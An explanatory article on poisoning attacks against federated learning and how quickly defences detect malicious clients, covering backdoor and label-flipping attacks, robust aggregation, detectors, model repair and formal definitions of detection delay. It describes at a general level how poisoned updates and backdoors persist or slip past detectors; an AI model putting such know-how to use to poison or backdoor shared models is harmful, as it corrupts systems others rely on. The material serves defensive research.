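# Time-to-detection in defences against poisoned federated learning: why delay matters and how it is measured

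## How does federated learning work, and how are malicious clients caught?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many owners. A central server holds the model. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back the changed model, but not the data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google (word prediction on its phone keyboard), Apple (speech recognition for Siri) and the Chinese bank WeBank (credit risk) among the method's users.

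Because the server never receives the training data, it has no direct way to check whether a client trained honestly. A malicious client can therefore send updates meant to corrupt the shared model, an attack called poisoning. Defences that try to identify malicious clients usually need several rounds of evidence. The time-to-detection is the time between a client's first poisoned update and the moment the defence flags that client. Any updates the client sends in between may end up in the model.

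### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. In federated averaging, the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, one round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (parameters).
2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes, and ends up with slightly different parameters.
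3. Each client sends its new parameters to the server. The difference between the new parameters and the old ones is the client's update, and sending one amounts to sending the other.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more data. The result is the global model for the next round.

As a formula, the averaging step is

w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

where the sum runs over the clients in the round, w_k is the parameter value that client k returned, n_k is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the number that all clients in the round hold together.

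For example, three clients might train a model with a single parameter, now at 1.0. Client A has 100 examples and returns 1.2, client B has 300 and returns 0.8, and client C has 600 and returns 1.1. The new value is the average of these, weighted by each client's share of the examples, or 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.02. In a real model, the server repeats this sum for every parameter, possibly millions of them.

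### Organisations and phones

A server can learn more about a client that takes part more often. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the cross-silo setting, typically 2 to 100 organisations train a model together. They are almost always online, the server can address each of them by name, and they usually all take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, the clients are up to ten billion phones or other small devices. The server draws a small sample for each round, 5% or more of the sample drops out before finishing, and the server keeps no client identifiers. A given device will probably take part only once in training.

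Google's keyboard is the best-documented case of the second setting. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a Japanese language model that trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, each in about 2.3 rounds on average, counting only rounds in which the server selected the device and received its update. In an English run of 5,000 rounds, a device could contribute at most once every six days, and any two contributions from the same device were at least 561 rounds apart.

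Both runs used Google's older system, in which the phones compute the updates. In the newer one, phones upload encrypted training data once and protected hardware on the server does the training. A phone could still supply bad data, but it no longer sends an update that it could tamper with. The older system also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that limits how much the server can see of any single client's upload. Most of the defences below need the server to read every update, so they would not run unchanged on such a system.

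### What a malicious client can do

The attacker may inject fake clients or take over genuine ones, and can use either to poison the model in two ways. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training examples, for instance by giving them wrong labels, and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, the client alters the update itself. Khan and colleagues rate data poisoning as much weaker, since the attacker can only send updates that result from training on bad data.

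The three-client example shows what model poisoning can do to a plain average. Client A holds only a tenth of the examples, yet if it returns 11.0 instead of 1.2, the new value jumps from 1.02 to 2.0. By choosing what it returns, A could move the parameter to any value. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a single faulty machine can skew any naive average arbitrarily. They add that a few machines sending only moderately wrong values, which are harder to spot, can still do significant damage.

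Attackers also have different goals. In an untargeted attack, they try to make the model worse at everything. In a targeted attack, they try to change its output on particular inputs. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, in which the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small red square in the corner of a photograph. When the trigger is present, the model gives the attacker's answer.

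Researchers therefore measure two things about the model. Test accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model labels as the attacker wants. Careful researchers leave out inputs that truly belong to the attacker's label. A model can have high test accuracy even when the attack almost always succeeds, so an operator who watches accuracy alone may see little wrong. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier for 100 rounds with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With plain averaging and a simple backdoor, test accuracy was 90.25% and attack success was 99.77%.

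### Three kinds of defence

The simplest defence replaces the average with a statistic that outliers cannot shift much. Yin and colleagues analysed two such aggregation rules, which treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean sorts the values, discards a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. Suppose five equally weighted clients return 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 11.0. The plain mean is 3.0, the median is 1.1, and the trimmed mean, after discarding the lowest and highest values, is 1.07.

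These rules limit the harm without identifying who caused it, so the attacker stays in the pool and can try again next round. They also cannot remove the harm entirely. For strongly convex problems, a well-behaved class, Yin and colleagues proved that any algorithm's error retains a term proportional to the share of faulty machines. Adding data to each machine shrinks that term, but adding machines does not if the faulty share stays the same. With enough malicious clients, the rules fail completely.

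A per-round filter examines the updates in each round and leaves the suspicious ones out of the average. FLAME, a common baseline, groups the round's updates by similarity to find the outliers, then caps the size of updates and adds random noise. A pure filter keeps no record of clients, so being excluded in one round doesn't count against a client in the next.

A client detector gathers evidence on each client over several rounds, then flags or removes suspected attackers. The usual reference point is FLDetector (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), which was built for attacks with many malicious clients. The server predicts each client's next update from that client's previous update and from how the global model has moved since, then measures the distance between the prediction and the update it receives. The reasoning is that an honest client's updates change predictably as the model changes,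 while crafted ones need not. The server averages these distances over a window of recent rounds, groups the clients by their averages, and treats the group with the higher averages as malicious.

Newer systems often mix the last two kinds. FedSurrogate filters every round and also keeps a running score for each client. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a detector that ignores the updates and tracks each client's loss (its training error) from round to round, looking for stagnation or sudden jumps. Its evidence comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Khan and colleagues consider too easy to defend to be a good test.

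Three rates describe how well a filter or detector separates malicious clients from honest ones. The true positive rate is the share of malicious clients that it flags, the false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. If 4 of 20 clients are malicious and the defence flags 3 of them along with 2 honest ones, the rates are 75%, 25% and 12.5%. Some researchers count updates instead of clients, which gives different figures when some clients take part more often than others.

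A defence can have a high true positive rate and still flag many honest clients. When Abacha and colleagues tested FLAME, it caught nearly every malicious client but also flagged about 32% of the honest ones, roughly five of the sixteen. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, average test accuracy was 57% with FLAME and 70% with no defence. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that scores every client's model on artificial data. One variant flags every client whose loss is not below the median. Taken as stated, that rule flags at least half the clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking.

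### After the alarm

A mild response is to drop the suspicious update. The server loses one contribution, and the client can take part again later. The server can also keep the update but reduce its weight. FedSurrogate replaces the layers that look poisoned with those of the most similar trusted client, then counts the repaired update at 0.3 of its normal weight. This makes a false positive less harmful, because a wrongly accused client still contributes something.

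Permanently removing the client is a more drastic step, and it prevents only future harm. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) observe in *FedRecover* that detectors need enough updates to decide with confidence, so malicious clients have often poisoned the global model before they are detected. To roll back to a clean copy of the model, the server needs to know the round in which the attack began, but it knows only the round in which it noticed the attack.

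The safe alternative is to remove the client and restart training, as FLDetector does. Every honest client must then repeat its work, which is a particular burden for phones. To reduce this work, Cao and colleagues have the server store the old global models and updates. During retraining, the server uses them to estimate most of what the remaining clients would have sent, instead of asking them. On MNIST with 40 malicious clients, attack success fell from 100% to 1%, the same as after full retraining, and the clients did 88% less work on average. The method needs extra storage and requires the server to have kept each client's updates from the start.

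### Why one odd update is not enough

Defences that remove suspected clients can easily remove honest ones by mistake, because honest clients differ. McMahan and colleagues treat it as a basic property of federated learning that one user's data will not be representative of everyone's. A hospital that treats mostly children, or a phone whose owner writes in two languages, will push the model in a direction that few other clients share. In a single round, that can look just like an attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that such differences are why FLDetector failed to detect malicious clients accurately in many of the paper's tests.

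Waiting for more evidence before removing a client reduces the number of honest clients removed by mistake. Suppose a test flags an honest client in 10% of its participations and a malicious one in 60%, independently each time. If the server removes clients at the first flag, it will have removed 88% of the honest ones after 20 participations. If it instead waits for five participations and removes only clients with three or more flags, it removes fewer than 1% of the honest clients and 68% of the malicious ones. However, malicious clients can keep sending updates during those five participations.

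In practice, false positives cluster on particular honest clients. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested a filter that uses client history against six attacks. Five clients' datasets accounted for 6.5% of honest appearances but 33.2% of the wrongful rejections. The filter rejected honest updates from those five 69.2% of the time, against 13.5% overall. In one of the tests, the most affected clients did not have an unusual mix of labels. An honest client with a 69.2% rejection rate would fail the three-in-five rule 83% of the time, more often than the malicious client in the example. Waiting for more flags helps when an honest client's updates are only occasionally unusual. If they are always unusual, the detector must learn what is normal for that client, which also takes repeated participation.

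When the clients are phones, the server sees few contributions from each one. Khan and colleagues conclude that defences that depend on a consistent client history, such as FLDetector, are incompatible with this cross-device setting. If contributions were spaced as in Google's English training run, a phone's fifth would arrive at least 2,244 rounds after its first.

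## What harm is done before a malicious client is detected?

The damage a malicious client does before the defence flags it depends mainly on how many of its poisoned updates enter the global model and how quickly honest training undoes them.

### How poisoned updates add up

Suppose the server averages K updates with equal weight, and one is poisoned. If that update deviates by d from what honest training would have produced, the average shifts by d/K. In the earlier example, client A had a tenth of the weight and returned a value 9.8 too high, so the parameter ended up 0.98 too high.

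If the client does the same in every round and nothing corrects the error, the error after D rounds is D × d/K. The harm therefore depends on the client's exposure, the number of its poisoned updates that entered the model before its removal. If there are several attackers, their exposures add up. For example, if 10% of the clients are malicious and the server picks ten clients at random each round, about one poisoned update enters the model per round, so a defence that takes 50 rounds to catch the attackers lets in about 50 poisoned updates.

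Honest clients usually do correct part of the error. They start each round from the poisoned model, and training on their own data moves it back towards a good fit. As a simple model, assume that honest training removes a fixed fraction r of the error each round. The error e then follows

e_(t+1) = (1 − r) · e_t + d/K

which gives, after t rounds of poisoning,

e_t = (d / (K·r)) · (1 − (1 − r)^t)

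This error is at most d/(K·r). The table shows the error for d = 1 and K = 10, with one poisoned update in every round.

| Rounds before removal | No correction | 1% corrected per round | 10% corrected per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 6.34 | 1.00 |

If each training round corrects 10% of the model's error, a malicious client that goes undetected for 100 rounds does only slightly more damage than one caught after 20. If each round corrects 1%, it does about three and a half times as much. The error also fades more slowly once the client is gone, halving in about 69 rounds at 1% correction, compared with about 7 at 10%.

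Cao and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for a related problem, the buildup of errors when a server estimates its clients' updates instead of requesting them. Each round shrinks the old errors by a constant factor and adds a limited new one, so the total levels off. Their proof assumes a strongly convex loss, and they warn that this assumption may not hold for neural networks. A neural network also has no single value of r, because honest training may quickly repair its general accuracy while barely weakening a backdoor.

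### Does early or late poisoning do more damage?

Honest training has more time to undo an early attack than a late one, so the same delay in detection should do less harm early on. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues tested this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) using label flipping, in which malicious clients train on mislabelled examples, such as airplanes labelled as birds. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Five of the 50 clients were malicious, the server picked five clients per round, and training ran for 200 rounds. The malicious clients took part only before round 75 in some runs and only from round 75 on in others. The researchers chose that round because accuracy was improving only slowly by then. They measured the recall of the attacked class, for example the share of airplane pictures that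 the model still labelled as airplanes.

Early poisoning lowered recall while it lasted. After round 75 the model soon recovered, and it finished with about the same recall as an unattacked model, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level. Late poisoning left final recall on CIFAR-10 about 10% lower than without an attack.

Even in the late attacks, most of the damage came from the last few rounds. When at least one malicious client took part in the final round, recall of the attacked class was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when every client in that round was honest. In the worst case, where the attackers labelled coats as shirts, recall was 51.5% instead of 89.6%. In the simple model, this means honest training corrected a large share of the error every round. A long delay in detection in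 the middle of such a run would do almost no harm to the finished model, while a delay of two or three rounds at the very end could do a lot.

Later experiments mostly gave similar results. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) trained eight kinds of model on MNIST for ten rounds, with a quarter of the clients malicious. These clients attacked in every round, in three middle rounds or in the last three. Label flipping in the middle rounds generally had little effect, while flipping at the end or throughout did more harm. They conclude that models can recover from early attacks, although they did not test an attack confined to the first rounds.

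*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that when attackers poisoned the first 120 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 and then left, clean training corrected the effect. It also reports that attacks which start too late are weak, because poisoning usually takes several rounds to work. The finding on late attacks fits the slow build-up in the table better than it fits the final-round results of Tolpegin and colleagues. One difference may be how much the attackers' updates are diluted, since a single attacker supplies a fifth of the updates when the server picks only five clients.

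Research on critical learning periods, early stretches of training in which a shortfall does permanent harm, points the other way. Yan, Wang and Li (2021), in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 64 clients, 12 of them in each round. Every client began with only part of its data, 30% in some runs, and later switched to all of it. If the switch came later than about round 20, final accuracy stayed lower however long training continued.

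Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *DeFL* that if attackers severely poison a model early in training, later training cannot repair it. Their server therefore treats a round as critical when a measure based on the size of the clients' gradients (the training steps they compute) has grown by at least 5% since the previous round. In critical rounds it excludes every client it flags. In other rounds it only reduces their weight according to each client's record, so a client flagged in all nine rounds it had joined would still count at one eleventh of its normal weight.

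DeFL did well in tests with 128 clients, 32 per round, over 200 rounds. Under one strong untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, the attack impact, a measure of lost accuracy, was 7.5 with DeFL and 18.3 with FLDetector. But four malicious clients took part in every round, so the tests cannot separate early damage from late damage. When the researchers raised the threshold from 5% to as much as 50%, fewer rounds counted as critical, yet accuracy did not fall significantly. They credit the reduced weights for this, but it is unclear how much the strict exclusion in early rounds contributed.

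The two lines of work disagree largely because they studied different kinds of early damage. In the 2021 experiment, every client was short of data, so there was no healthy majority to correct the model. In the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, 90% of the clients were honest and trained on all their data throughout. The early attack in those experiments also lasted far beyond round 20, and the model still recovered. This is fairly direct evidence that early label flipping by a small minority does no lasting harm.

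Tolpegin and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about stronger attacks. They gave every client a random share of the same data, whereas in the DeFL tests the clients' data differed widely and the attackers altered their updates directly. Neither group tested a strong model-poisoning attack confined to roughly the first 20 rounds, which would help show whether early damage from such attacks lasts. If it does, a detector that spends those rounds learning what is normal will flag nobody when detection matters most.

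### How long does a backdoor outlast the attacker?

Backdoors can fade much more slowly than the effects of label flipping. Honest clients' data normally contain no trigger, so honest training does not directly teach the model to ignore it.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, measured how long the backdoors from several attacks last, testing each under the same conditions. They first trained a model until it stopped improving. For the next 300 rounds, an attacker controlled 10% of the clients, which poisoned the model whenever the server picked them. Training then continued for 300 rounds without poisoning. They define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack in which the attack success rate stays above 50%.

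With plain averaging and a simple fixed trigger, the lifespan was 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Two attacks that optimised their triggers were still above 50% on CIFAR-10 when the experiment ended, giving them the maximum lifespan of 299. Two others had a lifespan of zero there because they had barely reached 50% or never did.

Late detection may not fully explain the maximum scores. Dao and colleagues noticed that optimised triggers could reach a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning had begun, because they exploit features that a clean model has already learned. A trigger that starts above the 50% threshold could therefore have a long lifespan without any lasting backdoor.

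The server's learning rate sets how much of the averaged update it applies. At a rate of 0.1, the fixed-trigger backdoor took hold more slowly but lasted longer than at higher rates. In the simple model, applying only part of each average likewise makes the error build and fade more slowly, though it levels off at the same height. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

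A backdoor survived even longer in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). Malicious clients took part for the first 400 rounds and then left. The paper's new backdoor remained effective for more than 1,000 rounds of honest training, while two older ones gradually faded.

Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, simulated four organisations, one of them malicious, that jointly train a system to spot unusual events in surveillance video. In one group of attacks, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack ended, but above 50% for only a few rounds. By the definition in *BackFed*, this backdoor would have a very short lifespan. Missing a quarter of the triggered events could still be serious in a security system, so a lifespan means little unless its threshold is also given.

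Their results also show that a stronger backdoor does not always last longer. The more intense attacks, which used more poisoned updates, reached an average peak success rate of 77%, compared with 57% for the less intense ones. In one setting, however, the intense attack's success rate fell below 25% within 53 rounds, while the milder attack's took 250. The experiments show that harm can continue after an attacker is removed, but they do not measure how much harm each extra round of delay adds.

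Some attacks can succeed in a single round. Dao and colleagues also tested a case in which the malicious clients took part in only one round and enlarged their updates to overwhelm the average. With plain averaging, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.4%. Detecting those clients a round later would not have prevented this, so a defence against such an attack has to act before the server averages the updates.

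### What does it cost to repair the model?

Removing a malicious client does not repair the model, and the server usually does not know when the poisoning began. Suppose a client sends its first poisoned update in round 900 and the server flags it in round 950. If the server knew that the poisoning began in round 900, it could restore the model from just before that round and repeat about 50 rounds. Otherwise, the safe choice is to repeat all 950.

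FedRecover, the method of Cao and colleagues, makes that repetition cheaper because the server estimates most of the clients' updates. For each remaining client it takes the update stored from the original run and adjusts it for the difference between the old model and the new one:

estimated update = stored update + H · (new model − old model)

H approximates how that client's update changes when the model changes. The server works it out from a few rounds in which clients compute real updates. When the researchers replayed the stored updates without this correction, the models were little better than random guessing.

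Errors in the estimates can build up, so the server periodically requests real updates. By default, it does so in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last 5 rounds, and whenever an estimate looks unusually large. In the MNIST tests, with 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests cover about 222 rounds, or 11% of the total, which accounts for the 88% saving mentioned earlier. In the example above, the clients would compute real updates in about 117 rounds instead of 950. The amount of computation still depends on how long training had run before the alarm, and hardly at all on how long the client had been poisoning it.

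Malicious clients that the detector missed can attack again whenever FedRecover's server asks them for a real update. The recovered models were still about as accurate as fully retrained ones, except when the server used plain averaging and the detector had missed at least 40% of the attackers.

Newer methods try to repair the existing model instead of starting again. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) compares the latest updates from flagged clients with those from everyone else. The server looks for parameters on which the two groups disagree strongly and which have large values in the global model. It sets a small share of these to zero (3% to 12% in the main tests), and the remaining clients train for a few more rounds to restore accuracy.

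In tests with 5 to 20 clients, up to nearly half of them malicious, the repair took 1 to 4 rounds, while retraining from scratch took 19 to 75. In one backdoor test with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, 3 rounds of further training reduced the model's accuracy on the poisoned data from 93% to 3%. Retraining took 37 rounds and reduced it to 2%. The method also needs little storage because the server keeps only the latest round's models.

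However, FedUP relies on each flagged client's latest update to identify the parameters it damaged. In the tests, the server detected the attackers in a round when they were sending poisoned updates. If a client has stopped poisoning by the time the server flags it, its latest update may not show which parameters it damaged. The server also leaves a minimum gap between repairs, for example ten rounds, so that attackers cannot disrupt training by triggering repeated repairs. Damage from clients flagged during that gap stays in the model until the next repair.

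In tests by Romandini and colleagues, the model recovered within 2 to 5 rounds when the repair was applied to an honest client by mistake. Such quick recovery could let an operator act on weaker evidence, accepting a few more false alarms to shorten the delay.

### When does late detection cost little?

Late detection does less harm if the server's averaging rule already blocks most of the poison. Dao and colleagues tested several rules against the fixed-trigger backdoor, with attackers active for 300 rounds. The table shows average attack success over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and then the backdoor's lifespan after the attack ended. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and norm clipping limits the size of updates.

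| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10: success, lifespan | FEMNIST: success, lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2%, 263 rounds | 65.2%, 48 rounds |
| Median | 59.5%, 6 rounds | 26.4%, 0 rounds |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6%, 20 rounds | 85.6%, 49 rounds |
| Krum | 5.1%, 0 rounds | 0.2%, 0 rounds |
| Norm clipping | 48.9%, 127 rounds | 66.9%, 51 rounds |

With Krum, this attacker could have stayed for all 300 rounds and achieved almost nothing, so catching it sooner would have helped little. The attack was more successful with the trimmed mean than with plain averaging, although on CIFAR-10 the backdoor faded much sooner once the attacker was removed. A robust rule can therefore reduce the harm that remains after removal even if it doesn't reduce the harm done before.

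The results depend on the attack. Against the single-round attack on CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.8% and norm clipping cut it to zero, because the enlarged updates were easy to distinguish. With Krum the rate was still 75.8%, because the enlarged updates resembled each other and Krum tended to choose one of them. One of the optimised triggers still reached 100% on CIFAR-10 with every rule in the table. An operator can therefore tolerate a slow detector only for attacks that the averaging rule is known to stop. Some attackers do so little harm that missing them hardly matters, such as certain clients that an earlier defence called AFA never blocked.

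Delay also matters less for accuracy when the server restarts training after an alarm, as FLDetector does, because the new model contains none of the removed clients' updates. If the detector has found all the attackers and nobody has relied on the poisoned model in the meantime, the delay wastes only computation and time. Romandini and colleagues point out that clients cannot safely use the compromised model during retraining, so they have to wait for a clean one. Google's Japanese keyboard model trained at about 79 rounds a day, and at that pace an alarm in round 2,000 would mean repeating about 25 days of training.

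## How is time-to-detection defined?

Time-to-detection is the delay τ − ν, where ν is the onset, the round of a client's first poisoned update, and τ is the alarm round, in which the detector first flags that client. If a client starts poisoning in round 20 and the detector flags it in round 33, the time-to-detection is 13 rounds. Two researchers can still get different numbers from the same run if they choose different start or stop events or measure the delay in different units.

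### The formal definition

The definition comes from quickest change detection, a branch of statistics that studies how to detect a change in a stream of measurements as soon as possible. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives the example of a stream of random numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500. The noise is ten times as large as the rise, so the change is not visible in a plot. The paper's algorithm raises the alarm at about step 1,000, a delay of about 500 steps. In federated learning, the stream is a client's updates, and the change is the switch from honest updates to poisoned ones.

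An alarm in a given round may depend only on what the server has received by then. An analyst who looks back over a finished run to find the round in which the attacker first looked odd is not measuring time-to-detection, because the analyst is using information the server did not yet have. An alarm before the attack begins is a false alarm and has no delay.

The treatment of false alarms affects the average delay over many runs. Suppose a client starts poisoning in round 20 in each of ten runs. In six runs the detector flags it in round 33, and in the other four it wrongly flags the client before round 20. Over the six valid runs, the average delay is 13 rounds. One standard formula counts each false alarm as a delay of zero, which lowers the average to 7.8 rounds and makes a detector that raises many false alarms look fast. Veeravalli and Banerjee use that formula only with a limit on the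 probability of a false alarm.

The average delay can also depend on when the attack begins. Pollak's version of the definition therefore takes the worst case over all onsets:

worst-case delay = max over ν of E[τ − ν | τ ≥ ν]

For each possible onset, the formula averages the delay over the runs without an earlier false alarm, then takes the largest of these averages. Lorden's older version is stricter because it also assumes the least helpful history before the onset, such as one in which the client had looked unusually honest. Lorden also added 1 to every delay, so an alarm in the same round as the onset counts as 1 instead of 0, and the delay in the opening example is 14 rounds.

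### One client, several delays

The following client's history shows how much these choices matter. The server picks the client in rounds 4, 11, 20, 27, 33 and 41.

| Round | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 and 11 | The client sends honest updates. |
| 15 | An attacker takes over the client. |
| 20 | The client sends its first poisoned update. |
| 27 | The client sends a second one. The server concludes that someone is attacking, but not who. |
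| 33 | The client sends a third one. The detector names the client. |
| 34 | The server excludes the client from this round on, so it contributes nothing in round 41. |

### When does the clock start?

The client was identified as malicious 18 rounds after the attacker took it over and 13 rounds after its first poisoned update. The server received nothing from the client between rounds 15 and 20, so no detector that reads updates could have reacted in that time. The first poisoned update is therefore the fairer starting point for judging a detector, but a hospital investigating how long an intruder controlled its computer would count from the takeover.

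The choice of starting point can determine whether a flag counts as a detection or a false alarm. Suppose the detector rescores the client's old updates in round 17 and flags the client. This is a detection after two rounds if time is counted from the takeover, but a false alarm if it is counted from the onset, because the client had so far sent only honest updates.

Some experiments avoid the issue by making the possible starting points coincide. In *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (Xie, Xian and colleagues, 2023), five clients trained honestly for 50 rounds while the server learned what normal updates look like. Monitoring and the attack both began in round 51. Every client took part in every round, so the takeover and the first poisoned update also fell in round 51. If the attack had begun in round 10, it would have run for 41 rounds before monitoring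 started.

Xie and colleagues' detector, FedRR, uses CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence against each client that cannot fall below zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that CUSUM's worst-case delay occurs when the attack begins with the first monitored observation, because the total is then at its lowest. The experiment by Xie and colleagues therefore tests the worst case, provided that an attack is equally visible whenever it starts.

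When there are several attackers, the delay of a general alarm should be counted from the first poisoned update sent by any client. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which introduces the FLANDERS detector, gives an example with 100 clients, five of them malicious, and 20 picked per round, where the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is about 68%. The first poisoned update from any attacker arrives after 1.5 rounds on average, while a particular attacker waits an average of five rounds to be picked. Suppose one attacker begins in round 20 and a general alarm is raised in round 27, 7 rounds later. If a second attacker had begun in round 16, the alarm would have been 11 rounds late.

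The FLANDERS experiments ran in Flower, a simulator that lets the researcher fix the proportion of malicious clients. Which clients are malicious may change between rounds, so a client that poisons the model in one round may behave honestly in another. It therefore makes little sense to measure how long a defence takes to identify an individual attacker, although the delay before it raises a general alarm can still be measured.

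### When does the clock stop?

In the example, the general alarm comes 7 rounds after the onset and the naming of the client 13 rounds after it. Statisticians treat the two tasks as a joint problem. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the work of the statistician T. L. Lai, defines a detection–isolation rule as a pair (T, d), where T is the time of the alarm and d is the decision about which kind of change occurred. *An Asymptotic Theory of Joint Sequential Changepoint Detection and Identification* (2021) describes a version with many data streams, where the method must also identify which streams changed while keeping the chance of misidentification low. This version fits federated learning well if each client is treated as one stream. In these definitions the alarm and the identification happen at the same moment, whereas a server can raise a general alarm and collect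 more evidence before it names a client.

In FedRR, when any client's CUSUM total crosses a threshold, the server raises an alarm and at the same time names the client with the highest total. On MNIST with one attacker, this took 4.1 to 5.1 rounds on average, compared with 7.9 to 22.3 for a simpler detector that used only the size of updates. The researchers set both detectors to raise a false alarm every 30 rounds on average when there was no attack. They don't report how often the named client was the attacker, so the figures measure the time to an alarm, not to a correct identification.

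Other methods raise an alarm without identifying the attackers. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) simulates an attack involving five of ten clients, starting in round 250 of 500. The alarm came on average in round 412 for a moderate attack, a delay of 162 rounds, and in round 335 for one three times as strong, a delay of 85 rounds. An operator would then still have to find the five attackers.

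Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, split the defence into two stages. In each round, the server first checks whether each client's model points in roughly the same direction as the previous global model and as that client's own previous model. If any similarity falls below a threshold, which suggests an attack, the server starts the second stage. It measures how far each model lies from the previous global model, then drops any model whose distance exceeds the average by more than a set number of standard deviations.

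The researchers set that number to 0.5 by default. If the distances of ten honest clients followed a normal curve, about three would exceed the limit. The system can use such a strict rule because the first stage is meant to keep it off when nobody is attacking. In tests with four malicious clients out of ten, the first stage had a success rate of at least 93% when the similarity threshold was 0.5.

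Both stages finish before the server averages the models, so the general alarm and the accusation fall in the same round unless the second stage misses the attacker. The second stage filters each round separately, so the first dropped model is a poor endpoint for time-to-detection because later poisoned models may still get through. Han and colleagues score the system by counting correct and incorrect decisions over the whole run. That score would be the same whether the misses came in the first 50 rounds or the last 50.

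Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, also check for an attack before trying to identify the attacker. Their server trains several copies of a small language model, each with its own random selection of clients. If one copy drifts from the others, the server flags possible poisoning and traces the drift to the clients that trained that copy. To save work, the server can run this check every few rounds instead of every round, but checking every tenth round could delay an alarm by up to nine rounds.

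Behfar and Mortier report time-to-detection, which is unusual. When each client was available in 20% of rounds, it was close to zero for their method and typically one to three rounds for their version of FLANDERS. They do not define which two events the delay is measured between, and they plot it as a curve over the rounds, whereas τ − ν gives one number per attacker. The near-zero values probably refer to the alarm on a model copy. In a separate test with three copies, 20% availability and 5% malicious clients, backdoor attacks caused only minor spikes in the measurements, and the server isolated no clients.

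A defence can also name a client in one round and exclude it in a later one. In the example, exclusion takes effect in round 34, 14 rounds after the onset. If the detector runs before averaging and the server drops the update from round 33, two poisoned updates have entered the model; otherwise, three have.

Published descriptions can be ambiguous about whether a defence blocks a malicious client's update in the round it detects the client or only in later rounds. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against label flipping that keeps a list of malicious clients. According to the text, the server leaves a listed client out of subsequent rounds, but in the algorithm the check comes before averaging and sets the client's weight to zero, which would also block the current update.

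Time-to-detection could also be measured up to the point when the server has repaired the model. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) is a defence for vehicles that jointly train a model to recognise road conditions, where an attacker might relabel uneven roads as smooth. In each round, the server filters out suspicious updates and lowers the rating of the clients that sent them. When a client's rating falls below a threshold, the server excludes the client and then removes the effect of its past updates from the model. Drivers who rely on the model are at risk until that repair is complete.

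### When does a client with a shrinking weight count as detected?

Some defences reduce a client's weight gradually. In AntiFLipper, each client reports how accurately the global model labels its data. A client with flipped labels reports low accuracy, because the model disagrees with its labels. The server lowers the trust score of clients with below-average accuracy and gives their updates less weight. From the third round on, it also counts the rounds in which a client's trust score is below a fixed threshold. After six such rounds, it lists the client as malicious.

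The server can therefore list an attacker in round 8 at the earliest, a delay of seven rounds if the attack began in round 1. In the tests with 100 clients, however, the threshold was a twentieth of the weight each client would get under equal weighting, so the attacker's updates have almost no influence by the time the server starts counting. If detection is defined as the round when trust first falls below the threshold, the delay could be as short as two rounds, which better reflects how long the poisoned updates had a meaningful effect.

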